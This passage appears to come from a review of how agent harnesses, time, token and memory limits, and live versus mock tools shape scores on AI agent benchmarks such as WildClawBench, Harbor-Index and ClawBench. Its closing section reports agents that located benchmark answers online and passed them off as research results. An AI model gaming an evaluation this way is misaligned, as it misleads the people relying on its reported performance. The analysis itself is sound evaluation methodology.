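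Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model performs from run to run. A bad run lowers a model's average score but not its best-of-three score, so a wide gap between the two means uneven runs. For Kimi, this gap was 0.142 in Claude Code and less than 0.1 in both of the other harnesses. GPT-5.5 was also more consistent outside Claude Code. Opus was more consistent in Claude Code, with a gap of 0.051 there and 0.089 in OpenCode. Opus is also the only one of the three models for which Claude Code is the native harness, but three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this.

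The three models kept the same order across harnesses, but they were fairly far apart to begin with, and the order could have changed with a closer rival. Changing the harness cut GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi from 0.077 to 0.040. GLM-5.2, which ran only in Claude Code, averaged about 0.68 there, which was ahead of GPT-5.5 in Claude Code but level with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The models' order did change within categories. On the seven model-development tasks, such as fine-tuning a model to answer visual maths problems, GPT-5.5 scored 0.623 to Kimi's 0.567 in Claude Code, but 0.564 to Kimi's 0.671 in OpenCode. On the four tasks that involve programming graphics processors, GPT-5.5's best-of-three score was 0.722 in Claude Code, 0.727 in OpenCode and 0.476 in Codex, its native harness. That drop is equivalent to losing full marks on about one of the four tasks, so it may be bad luck, but it hardly suggests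 that GPT-5.5 works especially well in Codex.

Across all categories, the native harness had the best average score in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and category. If the choice of harness made no difference, chance would produce between four and five.

These effects are much smaller than WildClawBench's, perhaps partly because the work is different. Li and colleagues used coding harnesses for largely coding work, and found from the records that general-purpose harnesses support such work in similar ways. They return failed commands to the model as text it can respond to, compress long histories and help the model keep track of its plans. Over 756 runs in Claude Code, the agents created 2,711 items with its task-tracking tool and updated items 4,632 times. OpenCode and Kimi Code CLI have lighter versions of this tool. WildClawBench's tasks include email, web searches and video editing,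 where harnesses probably differ more in what they provide. Its time limits are also minutes instead of hours, so a slow harness has less time to catch up. However, the two comparisons have no model in common, and neither study tested these explanations.

### Native harnesses against a plainer one

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, compared native harnesses with Terminus-2, a much simpler harness that lets the model act only through shell commands and has no built-in tools for viewing images or searching the web. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in both Terminus-2 and each model's native harness, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task.

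Models scored higher in their native harnesses here, but the gains varied widely. Based on the study's regression coefficients, the three GPT models scored on average 8.7 points higher (out of 100) in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the three Claude models scored 4.2 points higher in Claude Code. The two Gemini models gained only 0.5 points from Gemini CLI, too little to distinguish from no gain.

Shi and colleagues then selected 82 especially hard tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran newer models on them. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 13.4% in Gemini CLI and 11.0% in Terminus-2. With one attempt per task, these differences are seven, four and two tasks, so the last could easily be noise. Still, the three companies' models rank in the same order by size of gain as in the larger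 experiment.

After reading the records of runs, the researchers report that the native harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, let the model keep revising its work, while Terminus-2 pushes it through a fixed sequence of planning, executing and declaring the task complete. Terminus-2 therefore has no built-in stage for checking the result and going back. GPT-5.4 was also more likely to give up on difficult tasks in Terminus-2 than in Codex. On Harbor-Index, runs in the native harnesses used fewer tool calls and less model output, and fewer of them timed out.

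The study also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to read almost 6,000 runs on hard tasks and assign causes of failure. The table shows how often the judge assigned four of these causes, as a percentage of the runs in each row.

| Model and harness | Wrong factual answer | Bug in the solution | Blocked by the environment | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 27.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
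| GPT-5.4, Terminus-2 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 26.4 | 22.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus-2 | 23.2 | 17.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 25.0 | 17.7 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminus-2 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

Wrong answers and bugs were common in every row, and a native harness did not make them less common but mostly reduced practical failures. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 was blocked by its environment in 9.3% of these runs and delivered nothing in 4.9%. In Codex, those rates were 3.5% and 1.4%. "Blocked" includes cases where the agent lacked a tool the task required, such as a way to read a figure. The two harnesses barely differed for Gemini, which is consistent with its small gain in score.

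These percentages can mislead because a run that gets past one obstacle can still fail at the next. For example, GPT-5.4 passed the tests supplied with the task but failed the hidden ones in 9.6% of these runs in Codex and 4.9% in Terminus-2. The Codex figure may be higher only because more of those runs got far enough to have something to test. The judge's labels are also imperfect. Across all causes, their agreement with human labels was 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two panels of human annotators reached 0.66 with each other.

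Shi and colleagues analysed the scores on the 54 benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the 16 combinations of model and harness differ. The strongest direction was roughly general ability. The second separated all eight native combinations from all eight Terminus-2 combinations, with no overlap. So Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI seem to change a model's profile in a similar way, even though three rival companies built them for different models. This similarity is more to be expected if the benefit came from features they share, such as better tools and freedom to revise, than if it came mainly from each harness matching its own model.

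### Why a model might suit its developer's harness

A model is likely to suit its developer's harness to some extent. The developer can train the model on long runs in that harness, or in something close to it, which gives the model a lot of practice with its tool names, file-editing method and error message format. In another harness, the model has to work with formats it has practised less. Engineers can also adapt the harness to the model by watching where the model fails and adjusting the prompts and tools until it fails less. The harness would then suit that model even without special training.

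A test has to separate this fit from the plain quality of the harness. Suppose that developers A and B each have a model and a harness, and write s(A, b) for the score of A's model in B's harness. Then the fit is

F = [s(A, a) − s(A, b)] + [s(B, b) − s(B, a)].

Each bracket is the advantage a model gets from running in its own harness instead of the other one. If harness a is better than harness b by the same amount for every model, that amount raises the first bracket and lowers the second, so it cancels. Differences in overall model strength also cancel, because each bracket compares a model only with itself. This leaves the interaction, the part of the score that depends on which model is paired with which harness.

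For OpenAI and Anthropic, this test takes four conditions, including a Claude model in Codex, which none of these three studies ran. Li and colleagues come closest, because OpenCode can stand in for the missing harness. The average score in Claude Code minus the average score in OpenCode was about 0.02 higher for Opus than for GPT-5.5, and about 0.05 higher for Opus than for Kimi. With best-of-three scores, the same difference was 0.04 to 0.05 lower for Opus than for the other two models. If Claude Code does suit Opus, it makes Opus more consistent without raising its best scores.

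All of this is indirect evidence about training. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the harness's tools and one without, and run both in that harness. The next best would be to keep the harness fixed and change only a tool's format, from one the model knows to one it doesn't. The closest evidence so far is OpenAI's explanation of its ARC-AGI-3 results, that its models learn in training to rely on access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI trained the models, so this is probably true. But it concerns only one feature, which any harness could offer, and OpenAI had an interest in the higher score.

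Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a text can suit one model better than another even when neither was trained to use it. Each model wrote down lessons from a task it had completed, then attempted 19 other tasks with the lessons in its workspace. GLM-5.2's average score rose by 0.040 with its own lessons and fell by 0.012 with lessons written by LongCat-2.0. LongCat's score fell by 0.021 with its own lessons and by 0.049 with GLM's. Since GLM is the stronger model, LongCat writing worse lessons would not explain both results. Similarly, a system prompt that engineers refined on one model may well be a poor prompt for another.

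A native harness seems better than a bare terminal, but not clearly better than a capable harness from another developer. The main evidence that it can beat both is GPT 5.4's result in Codex on WildClawBench. That evidence would be more convincing if GPT-5.5 had shown a similar gain in Codex over OpenCode.

### When the model and the harness change together

Some benchmarks cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model because of how they assign harnesses. LongCLI-Bench (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks at the command line, ran closed models in their own developers' tools and open models in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Every comparison between a closed and an open model therefore also compares harnesses. If the closed models win, the reason could be better models, better harnesses or a better match between the two, and further analysis of the results cannot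 determine which. Running more tasks wouldn't help, because the harnesses would still differ.

Harbor-Index's "native harness" column uses Codex for GPT-5.5, Claude Code for Opus and Gemini CLI for Gemini. The label is misleading for six models from other companies, including GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they also ran in Claude Code. Opus passed four more of the 82 tasks in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, while the other six models' combined passes fell from 29 to 25. Claude Code may suit Opus better, or most of these tasks may have been too hard for the weaker models in any harness.

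Unlike LongCLI-Bench, Harbor-Index also has a column in which every model used Terminus-2. In the native column, GPT-5.5 passed 23 tasks and GLM 5.2 passed 7, a lead of 16. In the Terminus-2 column, they passed 16 and 8, a lead of 8.

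## Time, token and machine limits

A run that reaches a limit usually stops with the work unfinished. Evaluators set most limits, but some come from the harness or the company serving the model. A limit that is ample for one harness can stop another before it finishes the task.

| Limit | What it restricts | Why its effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Minutes from start to finish, including waiting for the model and for commands | Some harnesses take longer over each step |
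| Steps | Number of turns or model calls | Harnesses count turns differently |
| Tokens or money | Text the model reads and writes over the run, or its price | Some harnesses send far more text with every step |
| Length of one reply | Tokens the model can write at once | Some harnesses ask the model to continue a reply that was cut off |
| Time per command | Seconds before the harness kills a command | Many harnesses have no such limit |
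| Memory and processor | What programs in the container can use | Some agents install large packages where others write a few lines of code |

### Reasoning effort and extra time

Ding and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on WildClawBench at three levels of reasoning effort without changing the time limits, which average 881 seconds per task.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Tasks that timed out |
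|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 6.07 | $0.33 | 4 |
| Medium | 52.6% | 6.94 | $0.56 | 7 |
| High | 45.0% | 9.12 | $0.81 | 15 |

These time-outs come from the paper's table. The paper's text describes a rise from 6 to 15 tasks at high effort, but the table does not show the starting figure of 6.

The difference between low and medium effort is about the size of the noise, but the fall of 7.6 points from medium to high is probably real. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra thinking used up time the agent needed for acting. High effort had eight more time-outs than medium, which could roughly account for the fall. If those eight tasks would otherwise have earned the average of 52.6%, and earned nothing after timing out, the overall score would fall by 7.0 points. Assuming they earned nothing favours this explanation, because the grader gives a timed-out run credit for whatever it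 has produced. The paper doesn't repeat the high-effort runs with a longer time limit, which would be a cleaner test. The result is a good reason to avoid high effort under these limits, but it doesn't show that more reasoning makes GPT 5.4 a worse agent.

Some models reached the limits much more often than others. In the paper's task-by-task records for five models in OpenClaw, the number of runs that ended exactly at a limit was 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4 for GPT 5.4, 5 for Kimi K2.5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 for MiniMax M2.7. MiniMax averaged 8% on its timed-out tasks and Opus averaged 27%. One of those Opus runs earned full marks, on a safety task where avoiding harm presumably matters more than finishing.

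Ding and colleagues also changed the time limits. Halving them sharply lowered the score of every model tested, and doubling them raised scores moderately. GPT 5.4's score rose from 50.3% to 56.5%.

Some of that 6.2-point rise is probably chance. A longer limit can help only the runs that would otherwise reach it, unless the agent knows the limit and paces itself. Four of GPT 5.4's 60 runs under the standard limits timed out, with an average score of 6%, so even perfect scores on all four would have raised the overall average by only 6.25 points. The 60 runs averaged 54.9%, which is 1.6 points below the result with double the time.

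### How much of Claude Code's deficit was speed

In WildClawBench's comparison of four harnesses, all four models scored lowest with Claude Code, which also had more runs time out before producing anything to grade. It was the slowest harness for three of the models. If slowness alone explained the low scores, a longer time limit would close the gap.

The timings only partly support this. GPT 5.4 took 3.2 minutes longer per task in Claude Code than in OpenClaw and scored 1.9 points lower, while MiMo V2 Pro took 2.3 minutes longer and scored 10.3 points lower. GPT 5.4 had more time to spare, which may be why its score fell less. But MiniMax M2.7 got its best score in Hermes Agent, where it was slowest.

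GLM 5 lost the most, 11.6 points. For time-outs alone to explain this, about 16 more of its 60 tasks would have had to time out, each losing the 42.6% that GLM 5 averaged in OpenClaw. That is possible, since its runs took four minutes longer on average, but it is a lot. The paper doesn't report how many runs timed out in Claude Code or test it with a longer limit. Doubling the limit in both harnesses and checking whether the gap shrinks would settle whether time-outs explain the loss. A longer limit would probably recover some of the points GLM 5 and MiMo lost, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

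A run that times out might still have failed with more time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nine OpenCode runs stopped at a limit of 5,760 seconds, and six of them failed. The researchers then reran OpenCode with the 36,000 seconds they had allowed Claude Code. No run timed out, but the number of passes changed by only one, so extra time alone was apparently not enough for most of the runs that had failed at the limit.

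A harness's speed also depends on the software serving the model. With the Qwen models in that study, the way Claude Code's requests interacted with the server's cache roughly doubled the time each step took. The researchers gave Claude Code a longer time limit to compensate. Under a strict wall-clock limit, the slowdown would have looked like a weakness of Claude Code.

### Steps, single commands and single replies

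Counting steps instead of minutes removes the effect of a slow server, but it requires a step to mean the same thing in every harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. Every run had a 900-second limit. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-turn limit, but OpenCode had no turn limit because Harbor offers no such setting for it. What counts as a turn also differs between the harnesses.

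OpenCode's lack of a turn limit affected how its runs ended. With MiniMax M2.5, eight Goose runs failed at the turn limit and seven at the time limit, while no OpenCode runs failed at a turn limit and ten failed at the time limit. Of the 48 OpenCode runs with a recorded turn count for this model, 14 reached 40 turns, where Goose's limit would have stopped them. This difference in failures therefore comes partly from the settings, although Vats and Golev present the typical failures of each harness as its fingerprint.

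Limits on single commands are less visible because they are often a default inside the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and ran three open-weight models on the resulting 642 tasks in three harnesses. The mini-swe-agent harness has a shell as its only tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have tools for reading and editing files and no time limit on commands. To run a two-minute test suite in mini-swe-agent, an agent has to start it in the background and check on it later. In the records, agents spent part of their 50 minutes waiting for such jobs.

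The waiting did not obviously lower the scores. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of tasks in mini-swe-agent, 96.6% in Pi and 96.4% in OpenCode. Another model, Inkling, solved 89.9%, 84.1% and 91.6%, so it did better in mini-swe-agent, which has the 30-second limit, than in Pi, which doesn't. These comparisons don't isolate the limit, because the harnesses' tools also differ, and the tasks were easy enough for these models to leave little room for a difference. On tasks with long builds and a tight overall time limit, the 30-second limit could lower scores much more.

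The main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also put an upper bound on how much the 50-minute limit affected scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, all in mini-swe-agent, but the code it had written by then passed in 65 of them. A code change can be correct well before the agent has finished checking it. The other 13 runs were out of 642 tasks, so more time could have added at most two points to the score. By contrast, MiniMax M2.7 ran out of time on four of WildClawBench's video tasks and scored zero on all four.

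Dan and colleagues also softened the time limit in the three-harness comparison. If an attempt ran out of time without passing, they reran it once with fewer simultaneous runs and counted the second result. The rule covered every pairing of model and harness, but it gives the most second chances to the slowest pairings.

Replies can also hit a length limit. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-swe-agent. In 52 Claude Code runs, a reply reached the maximum length, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode does not do this, and a cut-off reply ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed.

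Raising the limit on reply length helped less than expected from these numbers. When the researchers raised it on 73 affected tasks and ran each task twice, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076). It would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the score across all 445 tasks, so the limit probably explains only part of the deficit.

### Memory and processing power

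A container has one memory setting for the amount the system reserves for it and another for the amount at which the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company set both to the same value on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with recommended resources for each task, a brief spike in memory use was enough to end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

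Anthropic then compared six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting (1x) capped resources at the recommended level, and the loosest had no cap. From 1x to no cap, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01) and the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

The settings in between suggest that the avoided errors did not simply become successes. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no ceiling, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided errors therefore leave more than 2 points of that rise unexplained, even if every one became a success. Anthropic's explanation is that generous resources make different approaches possible.

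For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only the standard library, which works under either limit. The tight limit therefore favors models that tend to use less memory, so a ranking of models could depend on which limit is set.

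The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the work needs less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because its API responds more slowly at busy times, but it has not measured this.

Anthropic recommends setting the ceiling above the reserved amount, but low enough that any difference between scores at the two levels is within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the reserved amount meets this condition. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to recalibrate time, memory and processing power for version 4.0. They gave every task eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. They also treat any change in an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires rerunning every model.

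### Cost as a result

When a limit is loose enough that agents rarely reach it, their token use can differ greatly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The score alone doesn't show this difference, so evaluations should report token use beside it as a second result.

Vats and Golev report an even larger difference between harnesses running the same model. They divide all the tokens a harness used, including those in failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved.

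| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although pass rates for the same model were only 0 to 8 points apart.

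The factor of 40 is hard to believe. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, so it used about 675,000 tokens in total, which is 13,500 per run or about 750 per turn. That is very little, because a harness normally resends the whole context at every step. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the prompt and tool descriptions alone took about 800 tokens in mini-swe-agent, the leanest of the paper's three harnesses, and 7,000 in OpenCode. Goose's total therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is sound because it compares totals, but that holds only if the totals count the same things. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose token use differs by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

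*What Does a Harness Buy?* offers a better comparison because it calculates the price of each run from the tokens that run used and the vendor's price list. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of three harnesses cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the difference was 3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference within the noise. Even if the difference were real, each of the five extra passes would have cost about 25 yuan, compared with OpenCode's average of 1.36 yuan per pass.

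The ratio depends on the model partly because different models take different numbers of steps. Suppose a harness sends P tokens of prompt and tool descriptions with every request, and each step adds h tokens to the history. If nothing shortens the history, the total input over n steps is

nP + h · n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of n, so a harness with a short prompt can still use many tokens if the model takes more steps in it. P is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-swe-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-swe-agent. If h were the same in both, mini-swe-agent would use more input than Claude Code once h exceeded about 360 tokens, roughly a short page of text. In the experiment, mini-swe-agent used the most tokens with this model. GLM-5.3-Flash took about as many steps in both harnesses, and it used more tokens in Claude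 Code because the requests were larger.

### Equal time, equal tokens and equal money

Whether a budget is set in time, tokens or money can change which of two harnesses it favours. Money differs from tokens mainly because of caching, where providers charge less for input they have already processed in a recent request. A harness that only adds to the end of the conversation gets this discount, while one that keeps rewriting the history to shorten it may not.

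Suppose harness A sends 10,000 uncached tokens at every step, while harness B sends 30,000 tokens, 90% of them cached. Input tokens cost $1 per million, or $0.10 per million if cached, and output costs little enough to ignore.

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Cost per step | $0.0100 | $0.0057 |
| Steps in 10 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| Steps with 600,000 tokens | 60 | 20 |
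| Steps for $0.30 | 30 | 52 |

If the task takes 40 steps, both harnesses finish within the time limit, but only A finishes when each has the same token budget, and only B finishes when each has the same amount of money to spend.

The comparison by money also depends on a price list that can change while the agents stay the same. Cached input costs 0.287 of the full price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.033 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the GLM rate, B would cost $0.0107 per step and get 27 steps for $0.30, fewer than A. Such reversals may be uncommon. When *What Does a Harness Buy?* applied each vendor's prices to the other's model, the three harnesses stayed in the same order by cost.

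The faster harness can also be the more expensive one. On WildClawBench, GLM 5 took 6.6 minutes and $0.44 per task in Hermes Agent, and 7.8 minutes and $0.13 in Codex. Hermes, where the model also scored higher, is better for a user waiting for an answer. But for thousands of overnight jobs, Codex allows three attempts for the price of one in Hermes, which may be the better choice if checking which attempt succeeded costs little. Giving each run the same number of tokens is mostly useful for comparing how economically two harnesses use the same model. It works poorly for comparing different models, because a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model.

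## Real tools and simulated services

When an agent sends an email during a test, the request can go to a working mail service or to a mock, a program that accepts the same calls and returns replies its author planned. Mocks are cheap to run and respond to every agent in the same way. But an agent that only meets planned replies never has to cope with a crashed browser or a website whose order button has moved. Testing with a working shell, browser and file system exposes the agent to such problems, but the evaluator loses some control over the run and may be unable to repeat it. *WebForge* (2026) argues that no earlier benchmark for browser agents was at once realistic, reproducible and easy to scale up.

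### Three test environments

Three benchmarks from the spring of 2026 have similar names but very different environments. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in isolated containers with scripted mock services, which can be set to fail at a chosen rate. In 38 of its 300 tasks, a language model also plays a user who reveals what they need only over several rounds of conversation.

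*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sends agents to 144 live websites to order goods, book appointments and apply for jobs. The agent uses the real site until it sends the request that would place the order or submit the application. Software attached to the browser records and blocks that request.

WildClawBench mixes real and simulated components. The shell, browser and file system work normally inside a fixed container. The email, calendar and chat services log the agent's actions for the grader, and the other people using them are simulated.

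| | Claw-Eval | WildClawBench | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 60 | 153 |
| Tools and services | Scripted services in a container | Working shell, browser and files; instrumented email, calendar and chat | Working browser on live websites |
| Other people | A model plays the user in some tasks | Simulated colleagues | None |
| Faults | Added at a chosen rate | Whatever occurs, with an option to add more | Whatever occurs, including bot checks |
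| What stays the same next month | The whole environment | The container, but not the web | Only the instructions |

Ding and colleagues rate WildClawBench as fully reproducible and ClawBench as not reproducible. The WildClawBench rating is generous because its search tasks send agents to the open web. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.8 web searches or page fetches per run, and a container can't preserve what those pages contained.

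Ye and colleagues object that WildClawBench ties its scores to the whole harness, so nobody can attribute them to the model. Claw-Eval's scores have the same limitation, because it runs models in its own harness. The difference is that people also use OpenClaw, the harness WildClawBench uses, outside the benchmark.

ClawBench also uses OpenClaw and shares four models with WildClawBench. Among those four, GPT 5.4 went from first on WildClawBench (50.3%) to last on ClawBench (6.5%), while Qwen 3.5 went from last (34.5%) to first (26.1%). The live websites may partly explain this, but the tasks also differ, and ClawBench gives no partial credit. GPT 5.4 also tended to stop early on ClawBench, averaging 13 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Qwen.

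A test can use working tools and still be unrealistic. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) points out that some benchmarks connect agents to real services but start them from artificial conditions. An inbox with five tidy messages, for instance, is easy to handle even in a real mail program.

### What working tools add

Real services return output that a simulation's author may not have anticipated. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared two ways of simulating tools from Lark, a workplace app. Simulations based only on the documentation returned generic error messages, while the real server returned specific codes in its own format. An agent that learns why a call failed has a better chance of fixing the call.

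An agent with a working shell may find that a program it needs is missing, and have to install it or do without. A service may refuse further requests for a few minutes, and waiting uses up some of the time limit. Live websites change their layout, show different versions to different visitors and may block automated ones.

An agent may also need to undo the effects of its actions. If it overwrites the wrong file, the original is gone unless it made a copy. WildClawBench includes a task about overwriting files, and its scheduling tasks require the agent to leave existing appointments alone. ClawBench blocks orders, so it can't test how an agent repairs a mistaken one.

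A mock service can reproduce some of these problems. When Ye and colleagues made Claw-Eval's services fail at random, the share of tasks a model passed at least once in three attempts stayed fairly stable, but the share it passed all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points. They interpret this as a loss of consistency rather than capability.

A modest fall in the success rate would produce much the same pattern, though. Suppose an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing on each attempt. It passes at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time and passes all three 72.9% of the time. If faults lower its chance to 80%, these figures become 99.2% and 51.2%. The experiment shows that faults lower the success rate, but not that they affect consistency in particular.

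Claw-Eval also gives a separate robustness score,

robustness = (types of tool that failed and later worked) / (types of tool that failed),

which is 1 if nothing failed. It covers only faults in delivery, such as time-outs and rate limits. Ye and colleagues write other problems, such as out-of-date or contradictory data, into the tasks themselves.

### How often tools caused the failure

Ding and colleagues examined 300 OpenClaw runs, in which five models each attempted all 60 tasks. They counted a run as failed if it scored below 50%, which gave 169 failures, or 56% of the runs. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In the paper's task-by-task record, Claude Opus 4.6 has 27 failures, five of which scored between 42% and 46%. Another three of its runs scored exactly 50% and don't count as failures.

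They labelled each failure by outcome and by process. The outcome could be a wrong or partial result, no result, a time-out or a breach of a safety requirement. The process label describes what went wrong along the way:

- a breach of safety policy
- running out of time
- a loop of writing and rerunning broken code
- a breakdown of tools or services
- a misunderstanding or planning error, without a clear technical fault

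Wrong or partial results were the most common outcome, so the agents usually produced something. Most of the missing results came from Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7.

The paper's text doesn't give the share of failures caused by tool or service breakdown. In the text, each failure has exactly one process label, but according to the chart's caption, a failure can have several. If the labels overlap, the chart's counts can't be read as separate shares of the 169 failures. Ding and colleagues conclude that coding trouble, unstable services and time pressure often occur together. MiniMax M2.7, for example, often ran out of time and also had tool or service trouble on many tasks.

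In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to inspect 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks, which cover web research, scientific programming and reproducing published results. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file.

This doesn't mean that barriers caused 40% of the failures. On the two programming benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. In Shi and colleagues' study, the judge looked for causes and chose "blocked by the environment" for only 3% to 9% of runs on hard tasks. These figures come from different benchmarks and also measure different things. Counting the faults an agent met will usually overstate how many tasks it failed because of them.

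### Whether a tool failure counts against the model

Ding and colleagues' category of tool and service breakdown includes faults that have little in common. Some are errors in routing requests to the model, and the model isn't at fault if a request never reached it. Another is a missing package, which is initially the responsibility of whoever built the container, although a capable agent may install the package or find a way to do without it.

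Rate limits are harder to assign to either the model or the harness. A harness can wait and retry without showing the model the error, which is how Zhang, Motaali and colleagues got identical data from seven models. If the harness passes the error on instead, models can respond to it differently.

Whether a fault in a tool or service should count against the agent depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a product should count every failure, since the user doesn't get the work done, whatever the cause. Someone comparing models under one harness should count a fault only if the model was told about it and could have responded. If no agent could have got past the fault, the test was faulty. The best way to check would be to give several models the same fault and see whether any of them gets past it. This is easy with mocks, but a live service may have recovered by the time the next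 model runs.

Evaluators handle these cases differently. In ClawBench, a run fails if an outside obstacle prevents the agent from completing the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a person complete every task in the same recording environment, so each task was possible at least once, but a website may treat a person and an agent differently. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes tests on live websites in which evaluators restart a run in a fresh session after a browser error. A dropped connection could therefore make a run fail under the first rule but only restart it under the second.

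### Pages that change and tasks that expire

*EverydayBench* (2026) measured how quickly a live test goes out of date. Its judge checks an agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cites. When the researchers had the same set of runs on all 77 tasks judged again, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Prices, review counts and available dates had changed, and the judge may also have been slightly inconsistent.

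That drop comes from judging old answers late. An agent that starts a month later will cite current pages, but some of its tasks may have become easier, harder or impossible. *WebForge* cites an earlier finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year.

Evaluators then have to repair the benchmark, and they do it in different ways. WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks on 15 live websites. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the developers of the Browser Use agent removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Skyvern, which develops another agent, made tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. The *Fara-7B* evaluators removed about 48 tasks and updated the dates in another 50.

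These repairs can move a score by several points. An agent that completes 500 of the original 643 tasks scores 77.8%. If all 55 removed tasks were among its failures, its score rises to 85.0% (500 of 588) without any change in its behaviour. *Emergence WebVoyager* recommends formally removing dead tasks and recalculating all earlier scores.

*RMSWeb* (2026) runs all its models within the same period, which makes them comparable with each other but not with last year's models. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) follows changes in demand by choosing a new mix of tasks for each release, then freezes the release so that later models take the same test. Neither approach makes old scores on live websites comparable with new ones. *TimeWarp* (2026) expects bot checks to become more restrictive, which may make websites harder for agents even if the tasks stay valid.

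### Answers found online

An agent with web access can sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues inspected transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, or in a paper on arXiv. The tasks came from AssistantBench, whose questions are supposed to require web research. From the final answers alone, these cases would have looked like successful research. The inspection may also have missed others.

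Agents can also benefit without finding the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure. In the mildest, the search results contain links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. In the second, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down where to look. In the most serious, it finds the answer, as in Kapoor and colleagues' eight cases. A check for copied answers would miss the first two levels.

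Not every search agent runs into this problem. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the correct solutions for three benchmarks and found no shared sequence of ten tokens. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against other leaks, because a reworded explanation or a program with renamed variables could pass the check.

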